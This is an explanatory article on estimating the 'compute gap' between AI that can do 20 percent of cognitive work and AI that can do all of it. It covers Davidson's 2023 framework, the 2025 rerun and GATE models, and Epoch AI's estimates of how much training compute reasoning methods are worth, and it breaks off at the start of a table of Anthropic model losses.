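# How much more compute full automation of cognitive work needs: estimates after the reasoning models and agents of 2024–2026

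## What the compute gap is and how it was first estimated

The compute gap measures how much harder it would be to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do all human cognitive work than AI that can do a fifth of it. Forecasters express it as a ratio between two amounts of computation, because AI systems have tended to become more capable as developers used more computation to train them. Tom Davidson introduced the measure in 2023 as the "effective FLOP gap" while working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. His best guess was a factor of 10,000. The size of the gap affects how long the world would have between AI with very large economic effects and AI that could replace human thinking throughout the economy.

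### Effective compute

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. The arithmetic this takes is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The largest training run Davidson knew of in July 2022 produced Google's language model PaLM and took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so 4 OOMs is a factor of 10,000 and half an OOM is a factor of about three.

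A count of FLOP leaves out improvements in algorithms, which allow a developer to reach the same ability with less arithmetic. Effective compute includes both:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the algorithms

Efficiency here is relative to a base year, which is 2020 in Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). As an illustration, Davidson suggested that one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. A training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would then count as 10^27 effective FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines effective FLOP equivalently in its forecasting tool, the *Direct approach interactive model*, as the physical FLOP that a given level of performance would take if algorithms had not progressed.

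The measure depends on Davidson's strong assumption that some amount of compute, perhaps an astronomically large one, would have been enough to train AI for all cognitive tasks with the ideas of 2020, provided that experts had a few years to experiment and design the training run. Under this assumption, better algorithms only reduce the compute required. If full automation needs an idea that no amount of 2020-style training could replace, the compute gap has no definite value.

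Reasoning models and agents, which developers have worked hard on since 2024, make the accounting more difficult. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding good results) to work through a problem in many steps before it answers. An agent is a model that uses tools and takes many actions in sequence to finish a task. Both can use a lot of computation while they work, but effective compute counts only the computation used in training. Davidson partly foresaw this. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger, and Davidson thought that such extra thinking time might cut the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, possibly more.

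### What counts as 20 percent of cognitive work

Davidson's definition of a cognitive task is broad: any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. It takes in office work, and also the part of a plumber's work that consists of looking at a leak, choosing a plan and deciding on each movement. To speak of a percentage of such tasks, one has to say how much each counts. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* weights a task by what people earn while doing it:

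weight of a task = total pay for time spent on the task ÷ total pay for all work

The weights stay fixed at their 2020 values. Otherwise the percentages would drift, because tasks that machines take over tend to become a smaller share of the economy, as growing food did. But fixing the weights also fixes the list of tasks, so AI that could do every cognitive task of 2020 might be unable to do some task that people invent later. Davidson granted that this objection has some force.

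AI "readily" performs a task, in Davidson's sense, if organisations would profit from using it after the necessary engineering and reorganisation, and could make those changes within a year if they prioritised them. A system that could write a company's reports only after a decade of rebuilding the company around it does not meet this definition. For AI to readily *automate* the task, there must also be enough computing power to run as many copies as it would take to replace everyone who does it. Davidson's simulations suggested that this extra condition seldom causes a delay, so the timing of automation depends mainly on the gap in training compute.

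The test depends on what organisations could do, whether or not they have done it, so AI could pass the 20 percent mark while its measured effect on the economy was still small.

Davidson called the 20 percent threshold fairly arbitrary. AI could reach a 5 percent threshold through one isolated success, such as automated driving, and by 50 percent it might already be transforming the economy. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it paid for labour, so 20 percent of tasks was worth roughly $10 trillion a year. By the same calculation, 1 percent was worth about $500 billion. Estimates of annual AI revenue at the time ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, so Davidson concluded that AI could not yet readily automate even 1 percent of tasks.

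### The estimate of four orders of magnitude

Davidson's central estimate for full automation was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He based it on an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra, known as Bio Anchors, which estimated training requirements by analogy with brains and other biological systems. Cotra's median for AI that would transform the economy was 10^35 FLOP, and Davidson added one OOM because doing every cognitive task is more demanding. The 20 percent mark is 10^32 FLOP, so the gap is 4 OOMs. Davidson's model puts the 1 percent mark about 2 OOMs lower still, near 10^30.

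Eight considerations went into the figure of 4, and Davidson gave each a relative weight from 1 to 5:

- The requirement for full automation caps the gap, since 10^36 is only about 12 OOMs above what developers had already reached in 2022 (weight 5).
- The AI of 2022 was so far from 20 percent of tasks that Davidson doubted a 300-fold scale-up would get it there, which lowers the cap to about 9 OOMs (weight 3).
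- If easy tasks need training examples that take a model seconds and hard ones need examples that take it months, the gap exceeds 5 OOMs (weight 2).
- AI is much better suited to some fields than to others, and the spread in projected scores on language tests, widened to allow for the variety of paid work, points to about 5 OOMs, with 8 plausible (weight 4).
- Within the single field of language, Davidson guessed that two more improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would cover the distance, which again suggests about 5 OOMs (weight 3).
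- Comparisons between animals, above all between chimpanzees and humans, suggest about 3 OOMs (weight 2).
- The correlation between brain size and IQ among humans suggests 2 to 3 OOMs (weight 3).
- Automating part of a job is awkward when every part depends on the others, so AI may achieve little until it can do nearly the whole job, and this argues for a smaller gap of unstated size (weight 4).

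Davidson gave a range of about 1 to 8 OOMs around the central figure, with the top of the range just below the cap of 9. A gap under 2 OOMs seemed unlikely because AI's abilities had grown slowly with compute, and a gap much above 5 seemed unlikely because a modestly larger brain appears to make a large difference to ability.

Davidson's estimate also depended on how much compute full automation would require. If 10^30 effective FLOP would be enough, his best guess for the gap fell to 2 or 3 orders of magnitude, because this requirement left less room above existing systems. If 10^38 or more was needed, it rose to 5 or 6. Existing systems also constrained the gap in the 10,000 simulations that Davidson ran with randomly drawn inputs. He redrew combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy, and the resulting median gap was 3.3 orders of magnitude.

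### Gap, remaining distance and crossing time

Arguments about how close full automation is often run together three quantities. Let E(x%) stand for the effective compute needed to train AI that can readily perform x percent of cognitive tasks, and E(today) for the effective compute behind the best current system. With logarithms to base ten:

compute gap = log E(100%) − log E(20%)

remaining distance = log E(100%) − log E(today)

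crossing time = OOMs to cross ÷ OOMs gained per year

Davidson's central figures put the compute gap at 36 − 32 = 4 OOMs and the remaining distance in mid-2022 at 36 − 24.5 = 11.5 OOMs. The remaining distance shrinks whenever someone trains a better system, and it falls below the compute gap once AI passes the 20 percent mark. The compute gap depends on the tasks and is measured relative to 2020 algorithms, so further training runs can change only people's estimates of it.

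The time needed to cross the gap depends on how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is the product of money spent on a training run, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. The *Takeoff speeds report* has a worked example in which spending grows at a continuous rate of 30 percent a year and the other two at 40 percent each, for a total of 110 percent. Dividing 1.10 by the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, converts this to 0.48 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. At that rate, crossing a gap of 6 OOMs takes about 13 years.

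A hypothetical example shows how these quantities differ. Suppose today's best system was trained with 10^25 effective FLOP, the 20 percent mark is at 10^28, full automation is at 10^32, and effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year.

| What changes | Compute gap (OOMs) | Remaining distance (OOMs) | OOMs per year | Years to cross the gap | Years from today to full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
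| Nothing (starting point) | 4 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Two years of progress go by | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| New evidence lowers both marks by 2 OOMs | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| New evidence raises the 20 percent mark alone to 10^29 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Investment doubles the pace | 4 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |

In three of these cases, full automation arrives sooner but the compute gap stays at 4 orders of magnitude. In the one case where the gap narrows, the date of full automation stays the same. A forecaster who moves that date earlier has therefore not necessarily changed the gap, and the reason for the change has to be found elsewhere in the forecast.

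### Why the gap mattered in Davidson's model

The table takes the pace as an input. In Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, the pace depends on how capable AI already is, because AI that can do some cognitive tasks can do some of the work of improving chips and algorithms. The gap determines how much effective compute lies between the marks, and therefore how long partly capable AI can contribute to this work before full automation.

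In a simple version of the calculation, if AI takes over a share x of the tasks in a research field, the human researchers can concentrate on the rest, and output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). That is 1.25 when AI does 20 percent of the work and 2 when it does half. AI can also do far more of its tasks than people did, which raises output further until the tasks left to humans limit it. Under Davidson's guess about how strong such bottlenecks are, output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − x)³, or about 2 at 20 percent and 8 at half.

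Davidson expected AI research to be easier to automate than the economy as a whole. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that by the time AI could do 20 percent of all cognitive tasks, it would be speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. For the higher figure, Davidson assumed that AI would already be doing 40 percent of AI research.

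The 20 percent mark also lies close to a turning point in the model. In a version without bottlenecks, Davidson wrote the total input to software research as

I = L^(1−f) × C^f

where L is the number of human researchers, C the effective compute running AI researchers, and f the share of tasks that AI does. The growth rate of I is then (1 − f) times the growth rate of L plus f times that of C. Davidson expected human investment to grow at about 25 percent a year once governments and companies grasped what AI was worth, and effective compute at about 100 percent. AI's contribution, f × 100 percent, overtakes 25 percent when f reaches a quarter. Bottlenecks would push that point somewhat higher. Below it, people's willingness to spend mostly sets the pace. Above it, AI increasingly does.

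At an average of 0.5 OOMs a year from human investment alone, crossing a gap of 4 OOMs takes 8 years. The full model includes more sources of delay, and it gave about 12 years without AI's own contribution. With that contribution, it gave about 5 years, and the median across the random simulations was 3. These figures use the 2023 inputs, some of which changed in later versions of the model. Davidson estimated that a gap of only 2 OOMs would take 2 to 3 years to cross on human investment alone, largely because one developer could put a much greater share of the world's chips into a single training run.

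### Judgement and the shape of the curve

Davidson ranked the gap second among the inputs that determine the speed of the transition, after the requirement for full automation, and described the evidence for its size as weak. The list of weights shows how much of the figure is personal judgement. In comments on the draft, published as *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reader called the gap probably the most important input and rated the problems with its evidence as highly severe.

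The reviewer's main argument is that the gap is supposed to measure the distance between the paid tasks that are easiest for AI and those that are hardest, and progress within one field does not show that distance. AI has already covered the whole human range in some fields while barely entering others, so the compute that separates an amateur Go player from a champion does not measure the gap. Comparisons of brain size place ability on a single scale, so they leave out the ways in which AI's strengths differ from people's. At best they give a minimum for the gap. When several arguments each give a minimum, it is reasonable to take the highest, but Davidson had in effect averaged them.

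This is a good objection, and Davidson conceded part of it, noting in the companion post that the brain comparisons leave out AI's uneven strengths. Accounting for it raises the estimate above 4 OOMs. It is hard to say how far above, because the difficulty of automating jobs piecemeal lowers the estimate and Davidson did not quantify that effect. The same reviewer also suspected that full automation might come much sooner than the whole framework allows. Prompting a model to reason step by step, known as "chain of thought", seemed to the reviewer to be a qualitative change that measures of algorithmic efficiency could not capture, and another such technique might bring full automation within a few years.

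The model also implies, counterintuitively, that a narrower gap delays full automation if the requirement for full automation stays fixed. The 20 percent mark is then higher, so AI starts to help with research later. When Davidson varied the inputs, shortening the time between the two marks by two years delayed full automation by about three years. This result assumes that nothing else changes. Evidence that full automation is easier than people had thought would both narrow the gap and bring the date forward.

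The curve that links effective compute to the share of tasks AI can do also gives an odd result. Davidson estimated only the compute needed for 20 percent and 100 percent of tasks, and filled in the rest by what the full report calls a "pretty hacky method". Each further OOM of compute unlocks more tasks than the one before, and the distance from 1 to 20 percent is always half the distance from 20 to 100 percent. Suppose new evidence raises the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 and leaves the 20 percent mark at 10^32. The gap from 20 to 100 percent grows from 4 OOMs to 7, so the distance from 1 to 20 percent grows from 2 OOMs to 3.5, and the 1 percent mark drops from 10^30 to 10^28.5. Because of the fixed ratio, evidence that the hardest tasks need more compute lowers the estimate for the easiest ones by a factor of about 30.

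Davidson did not believe the rule either, and the report's best guess was that the distance from 1 to 20 percent is about as large as the distance from 20 to 100 percent, or larger. But building that into the model would have produced contradictions for anyone who expected full automation to need little compute. With full automation at 10^30 and a gap of 4 OOMs, equal distances would put the 1 percent mark at 10^22. Training runs had passed that level well before 2022, so AI would already have been able to add more than $500 billion a year to the world economy. Davidson chose the shorter distance to allow for scenarios in which full automation needs little compute, and suspected that the exact curve mattered much less than the size of the gap.

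## Two 2025 models that kept a wide gap: the rerun takeoff model and GATE

Two models from 2025 use Davidson's framework with newer inputs. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, an early 2025 post on the forum LessWrong by an author whom commenters call John, reran the Full Takeoff Model and moved the date of full automation from about 2040 to about 2030. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how AI investment and automation would affect the world economy. The rerun's central case keeps Davidson's compute gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and GATE's default settings imply a gap of 5 to 6. Neither model contains new evidence about the width of the gap. The rerun's earlier date comes from a faster pace and a shorter remaining distance.

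### A faster pace

In Davidson's original settings, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI later found that the physical computation developers used in training was growing 4- to 5-fold a year, while algorithms became about 3 times as efficient each year. The rerun's author multiplied the two to get growth of about 12-fold a year.

The post calls this "5 times faster", which compares the two yearly multipliers. The time needed to cross a gap depends on their logarithms, 0.40 and 1.08 OOMs a year, so the new pace is really about 2.7 times the old one. For Davidson's gap of 4 OOMs:

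at 2.5-fold a year: 4 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 10 years

at 12-fold a year: 4 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 3.7 years

The simulation has no single setting for the growth of effective compute, so the author set 12-fold growth indirectly. For hardware, the main change was to raise annual growth in the share of the world's chips used for training from 55 to 150 percent. The author left total spending on chips unchanged because the AI boom had not yet expanded chip production much. For software, each doubling of research inputs in the model brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so efficiency triples each year if inputs grow 2.4-fold (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). The author chose 2.4 to produce that tripling, not by counting researchers or computers. The faster growth alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

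In the full simulation, crossing the gap took 4 years with the original settings and 2 to 3 with both of the author's changes, a smaller reduction than the simple division suggests. The original settings already had training's share of chips growing by 110 percent a year after "wake-up", the point in Davidson's model at which investors grasp what AI is worth. AI's contribution to research also speeds up the crossing. The newer data therefore mostly affect the years before the crossing, which starts in 2026 instead of 2036 with both changes.

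The time needed to cross 4 OOMs depends on the assumed pace of growth. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a forecast from a non-profit that tests AI systems, assumes compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, excluding software improvements. Combined with Epoch AI's factor of 3 for algorithms, that makes about 8-fold a year, and 4 OOMs take 4.5 years. The rerun also considers a faster case, in which reasoning methods had raised algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 10-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow at least 40-fold a year and cross 4 OOMs in about 2.5 years.

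### A lower requirement

The author's other change was to estimate the requirement for full automation from what existing AI could do. The author judged that late-2024 systems such as OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could readily automate 1 to 10 percent of AI research tasks, with a central guess of 2.5 percent.

The author also needed these systems' effective compute to place them on Davidson's curve. Meta had published the size of Llama 3.1 405B and the amount of text it was trained on, which imply about 3 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Allowing for better algorithms since 2022, the rerun's base year, raises this to about 5 × 10^26 effective FLOP. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published such figures, so the author inferred their models' sizes from their prices and estimated about 10^27 effective FLOP for the best systems.

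On Davidson's curve, full automation lies 6 OOMs above the 1 percent mark. A system at 2.5 percent is about 0.7 OOMs past that mark, so it is 5.3 OOMs short of full automation. Adding 5.3 OOMs to 10^27 gives 2 × 10^32, almost 4 OOMs below Davidson's requirement of 10^36.

| | Davidson's central case | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of tasks (effective FLOP) | 10^32 | 2 × 10^28 |
| All tasks (effective FLOP) | 10^36 | 2 × 10^32 |
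| Compute gap (OOMs) | 4 | 4 |
| Remaining distance from 10^27 (OOMs) | 9 | 5.3 |

The curve has moved down by 3.7 OOMs without changing shape. The 20 percent mark is now only 1.3 OOMs above the systems of late 2024, or a little over a year away at 12-fold annual growth. In the simulation, the 2025 generation of models therefore automated about 20 percent of AI research tasks. The author attributed this jump to the curve's shape and expected a smoother rise.

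With the lower requirement alone, full automation moved from 2040 to 2032, and with both changes it moved to late 2028. The author attributed about half of the total shift to faster growth. But by the post's dates, the lower requirement matters more, because it brings full automation forward by 8 years on its own, compared with 5 or 6 for faster growth. It is also the more debatable change, as the author acknowledged.

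The lower requirement also makes full automation look more physically feasible. The post estimates that energy supply would start to block larger training runs at about 10^29 physical FLOP, and a shortage of data would do so at about 10^30. If physical compute grows 4-fold in every 12-fold overall increase, it provides a little over half of the OOMs. Covering 5.3 OOMs then takes a training run of roughly 3 × 10^28 FLOP, while covering 9 takes about 3 × 10^30, which is past both limits.

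Davidson's best guess for the gap was smaller when the requirement was lower, and the same reasoning suggests a gap of about 3 orders of magnitude for a requirement of 2 × 10^32. A rerun that followed this reasoning would have narrowed the gap as it lowered the requirement.

### How much depends on the 2.5 percent

The remaining distance of 5.3 OOMs depends only on the guess of 2.5 percent and the assumed shape of the curve. The estimate of 10^27 effective FLOP does not affect it, because if the true figure were ten times larger, the requirement would also be ten times larger.

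The post's evidence for 2.5 percent is indirect. It makes it plausible that AI was of some use, but it doesn't include a count of the tasks that AI could take over. On RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, the best systems of late 2024 scored about as well as human researchers who had 4 hours, although people improved far more when given extra time. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI expected automation of their field to come at first mainly through software engineering. The author also checked the estimate against pay. Automating 1 percent of the work of a researcher who earns $500,000 a year should be worth roughly $500 a month, and the author thought researchers would probably pay more than that for AI tools.

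The author warned that the true share might be as low as 0.25 percent or as high as 15 percent. The table shows what those values would imply if each doubling of the share takes about 0.46 OOMs of effective compute. This assumption closely reproduces the post's central figure. The 0.25 percent row extends the assumption below Davidson's 1 percent mark.

| Share of AI research tasks automated in late 2024 | Requirement for full automation (effective FLOP) | Remaining distance (OOMs) | Years at 12-fold growth |
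|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 7 × 10^33 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| 1% | 8 × 10^32 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| 2.5% | 2 × 10^32 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 10% | 2 × 10^31 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| 15% | 1 × 10^31 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

Between the extremes, the guess changes 60-fold and the requirement changes by 2.7 OOMs, but the date moves by only two and a half years because effective compute is growing so fast. At the old pace of 2.5-fold a year, the same uncertainty would move the date by about 7 years.

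Using AI research to locate the curve for the whole economy has another problem. At the wake-up point in Davidson's model, AI can do 20 percent of AI research tasks but only 6 percent of all tasks. If the same proportion held in late 2024, 2.5 percent of AI research tasks would correspond to 0.75 percent of all tasks, and the remaining distance would be about 6.1 OOMs. The author knew about this difference and expected it to be partly offset by another simplification, which left out AI's help with research in the early years.

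More importantly, one observation cannot show how steep the curve is. If AI could indeed do 2.5 percent of tasks at 10^27 effective FLOP, that would fit both a curve with 4.5 OOMs between 1 and 100 percent, which puts full automation at about 10^31, and a curve with 8 OOMs, which puts it at about 10^34. To tell them apart, forecasters would need the share of tasks that AI could do at a second, well-separated level of effective compute. The author suggested sampling different points on the curve to learn its shape, but the rerun uses only one.

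### Three scenarios

The author varied the gap in three scenarios. Each gap runs from 1 to 100 percent of tasks, and two-thirds of it lies above the 20 percent mark if Davidson's proportions hold.

| Scenario | Share of AI research tasks, late 2024 | OOMs from 1 to 100 percent | Implied compute gap (OOMs) | Growth of compute and algorithms | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 | 3 | No slowdown | End of 2026 |
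| Central | 2.5% | 6 | 4 | Modest slowdown | 2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 | 5.3 | Severe slowdown | 2035–2036 |

The author did not estimate these gaps from evidence. The gap in the aggressive scenario was narrowed to lower the requirement for full automation without assuming that AI could already do an implausible amount of research. A narrower gap causes a delay in Davidson's simulation but not in these scenarios, because the author calculated them in spreadsheets where AI does not speed up research until about a year before full automation.

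Each scenario also changes several inputs at once. In the conservative one, growth in training compute falls from 4-fold to 1.5-fold a year by the early 2030s, and algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year throughout. If effective compute instead grew at a constant 12-fold a year, it would close this scenario's gap of 8 OOMs in 7.4 years, bringing full automation in about 2032. Much of the delay to 2035 or 2036 therefore comes from the slowdown, which the author likened to an "AI winter", rather than from the wider gap.

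In the central scenario, people still do most of the important work through 2026 and 2027, and progress takes off only in 2028, when AI can do more than 80 percent of AI research. Effective compute then grows by about 10 OOMs in the two years around full automation, with roughly three-quarters of that growth after full automation. So a gap of 4 OOMs can take years to cross, even in a model where the next several OOMs take months.

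### The predictions for 2025 and 2026

In the central scenario, AI could automate about 10 percent of AI research tasks by the end of 2025 and at least 20 percent by the end of 2026. These figures are as hard to check as the original 2.5 percent, but some of the author's other predictions are easier to test.

The author expected revenue at the leading AI companies to grow 3- to 10-fold in 2025, or 10-fold or more in the aggressive scenario. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts that year's growth at 200 to 300 percent (3- to 4-fold) for OpenAI and about 800 percent (9-fold) for Anthropic, both within the central range. The author also thought Anthropic would probably reach AI Safety Level 3, the company's category for models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic activated the corresponding safeguards in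 May 2025 as a precaution. The author was only partly right about OpenAI's o4, which came out in 2025 as a smaller version, o4-mini.

The central scenario for 2026 had AI producing strong first drafts of academic research for people to refine. AI has gone well beyond this in mathematics and computer science. Scott Aaronson reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a complexity theory problem open since the late 1970s. The scenarios' author had listed research done mostly by AI as a sign of the aggressive scenario, along with near-complete success on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by around the end of 2025. According to Benjamin Todd's count in October 2026, models had reached 94 percent by September, some months after that date.

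But in the aggressive scenario, AI could also do every cognitive task by the end of 2026, and that has not happened. There is also no clear evidence of the mass layoffs projected for some industries in the central scenario. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement in August 2026, although employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. So AI's progress in mathematics looks like the aggressive scenario, while its effect on employment looks like the central scenario or a slower one. A model that describes AI's abilities with a single number, the share of tasks AI can do, cannot represent this difference well.

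In the central scenario, the leading models of 2027 are trained in data centres costing about $10 billion. In reply to a commenter, the author agreed that the data centres would very likely cost more, and cited Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent only $400 million on training GPT-4.5, compared with $7 billion on all its computing in 2024. If a training run takes about 5 percent of a company's computing budget instead of half, the forecast for the run itself may still be roughly right. But the company also has to pay for the other 95 percent, so the low cost of the run does not show that it can afford to keep scaling.

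### GATE's gap as a fraction

*GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) calculates how much an economy would invest in chips, research and ordinary capital if a planner chose the spending that was best for people's consumption over time. The calculation requires a curve relating effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can automate. Epoch AI took the idea of the gap from Davidson.

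GATE's curve is simpler than Davidson's. By default, machines have already automated 10 percent of all tasks at the start of 2025, and full automation requires T = 10^36.5 effective FLOP. If Δ is the gap in OOMs, the share stays at 10 percent until effective compute C reaches T ÷ 10^Δ. From there to T, it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

share automated = 10% + 90% × (log C − log T + Δ) ÷ Δ

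Each further OOM in this range automates the same share of all tasks, about 15 percent at the default gap, but in Davidson's curve each OOM automates more than the last.

Epoch AI sets the gap by means of a fraction. With E(start) for the largest training run at the start of 2025:

gap fraction = (log E(100%) − log E(20%)) ÷ (log E(100%) − log E(start))

The fraction is the compute gap divided by the remaining distance. At a fraction of 1, further automation begins as soon as anyone trains a larger system than today's, while at 0, AI automates nothing new until it can do everything. The paper gives the default as 0.55 in one place and 0.52 in another. Epoch AI took Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, as the largest training run, so the remaining distance is 36.5 − 25.7 = 10.8 OOMs. The gap is 5.9 OOMs at a fraction of 0.55 and 5.6 at 0.52.

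Epoch AI based the default on studies suggesting that AI could automate a substantial share of work over the next decade. It assumed that compute would grow by 5 OOMs in that time, which puts the start of substantial automation at about 10^30.5 FLOP. That is 6 OOMs below the requirement for full automation, which gives a fraction of about 0.55 (6 ÷ 10.8). Epoch AI described its evidence as weak and allowed fractions from 0.4 to 0.8, or about 4.3 to 8.6 OOMs. The lower end assumes that 2 OOMs could take AI from insignificance to automating half the economy, so automating all of it would take 4. The upper end assumes that automation starts to increase after only 2 more OOMs of scaling.

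This argument converts years into compute, so the result depends heavily on how fast compute grows. Five OOMs in a decade is only 3.2-fold growth a year. If physical compute grows 4-fold a year, it gains 6 OOMs in a decade, which leaves a gap of 4.8. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the rerun, it gains 10.8 OOMs in a decade, which covers the entire remaining distance and leaves no gap. We can infer little about the gap from a forecast that AI will automate much work within ten years unless we also know how much effective compute will grow in that time.

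The fraction also makes the gap depend on how advanced today's AI is. Suppose a company trains a system 100 times larger than Gemini Ultra, and a GATE user updates the starting point but leaves the fraction at 0.55. The remaining distance falls from 10.8 to 8.8 OOMs, and the gap falls from 5.9 to 4.8. In the model, reaching the 20 percent mark now takes about ten times more compute than before, although nobody has learned anything new about the tasks. To keep the mark where it was, the user would have to raise the fraction to about 0.67. Lowering the requirement also shrinks the gap. With T at 10^33, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the default fraction gives a gap of 4 OOMs.

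GATE also mixes base years. It measures effective compute against the algorithms of 2025, but takes its requirement from Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report without adjusting for the algorithmic progress in between. At 3-fold a year, five years of progress amount to 2.4 OOMs. Subtracting this lowers the requirement to 10^34.1, the remaining distance to 8.4 OOMs and the gap, at the default fraction, to 4.6 OOMs. The two 2025 models also have similar estimates of where AI stood, though their different base years obscure this. Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25 FLOP with 2025 algorithms is equivalent to about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, close to the rerun's starting point of 10^27.

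Even without that correction, GATE's 5.9 OOMs does not measure quite the same gap as Davidson's. The formula for the fraction refers to 20 percent of tasks, but the curve starts at 10 percent and reaches 20 percent 0.7 OOMs later. The gap from 20 percent is 5.3 OOMs. GATE's initial 10 percent also includes automation from before modern AI, which Epoch AI estimated partly from changes in work between 1987 and 2017. If Davidson's threshold means a fifth of the tasks that people still do, the gap is about 4.8 OOMs.

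Unlike the strict measure of effective compute, GATE accounts for the extra computation that reasoning models use at run time. By default, 2 OOMs more at run time can replace 1 OOM in training, up to a maximum of 5 OOMs at run time. A training run of 10^34 FLOP could then be enough for full automation, instead of 10^36.5. This also lowers the 20 percent mark by 2.5 OOMs, so the gap stays the same. With a fully trained system, the hardest tasks take about 10^24 FLOP a year for each worker replaced. At the limit of the substitution they take 10^29, which is ten times all the computing power available for running AI in GATE at the start of 2025.

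Epoch AI advised users to keep the gap within the recommended range partly because a very small gap makes automation so abrupt that the program may have trouble finding the best path for investment. GATE is therefore poorly suited to testing a gap of 1 or 2 OOMs, even though Davidson's original range included those values.

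## How much training compute reasoning methods were worth

In both 2025 models, the effect of reasoning methods was an assumption. In the rerun's faster case, these methods raised algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 10-fold a year, and GATE used a fixed exchange rate between run-time and training compute. Later in 2025, Epoch AI estimated from test scores that the first reasoning models did about as well as ordinary models would have with ten times more training compute, a gain of 1 OOM, though its estimates ranged from no gain to 2 OOMs. Such a gain brings full automation closer, but it narrows the compute gap only if it helps more with the hardest tasks than with the easiest fifth.

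### Two ways to raise performance

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. To make a reasoning model, the developer supplies problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or coding tasks with tests to pass. The model writes out many attempts step by step, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely.

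The resulting model reasons better and can make good use of a much longer chain of thought, so users can get better answers by letting it reason for longer, without further training.

Neither improvement requires a larger pretraining run. Epoch AI thought the early reasoning models had most likely taken less than 20 percent more training compute than the models they were built on. OpenAI's o1 therefore took almost the same amount of training FLOP as its likely predecessor, GPT-4o. Effective compute can count the difference in capability only as more efficient algorithms, even though part of it comes from computation that users pay for every time they run the model.

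### The compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have had to grow to give the same improvement without the new method. Epoch AI estimated it in four steps:

1. Collect the training compute and benchmark scores of models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score at each level of pretraining compute.
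3. Find the compute at which this curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
4. Divide that figure by the training compute of the non-reasoning model it was built on.

GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much training compute, or 0.95 OOMs more, to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI repeated the calculation on two mathematics tests, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and compared GPT-4o with o1-preview, o1 at two levels of effort, and o3. It also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at several limits on thinking length. For both companies' models, the gains were equivalent to multiplying training compute by between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

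The gain depended heavily on the test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with its longest thinking limit was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH, while Anthropic's gained more on MATH.

Some comparisons rest on guesses about how the companies built their models. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in more than its reasoning training. Epoch AI had too few data points to fit curves for the Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok families, and it had no compute estimates for Google's Gemini. Some test questions may also have leaked into the training data.

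The fitted curve relates GPT models' scores to compute alone, although later models also had better pretraining methods. This overstates the effect of compute, so the resulting estimate may understate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. For very large gains, the comparison is also purely hypothetical, because there is not enough text to pretrain a model many OOMs larger than those of 2025.

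### What the companies' own measurements add

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that help with the uncertain pairs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) in reply to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. It gave Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, reported these losses alongside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into a single scale of ability.

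| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
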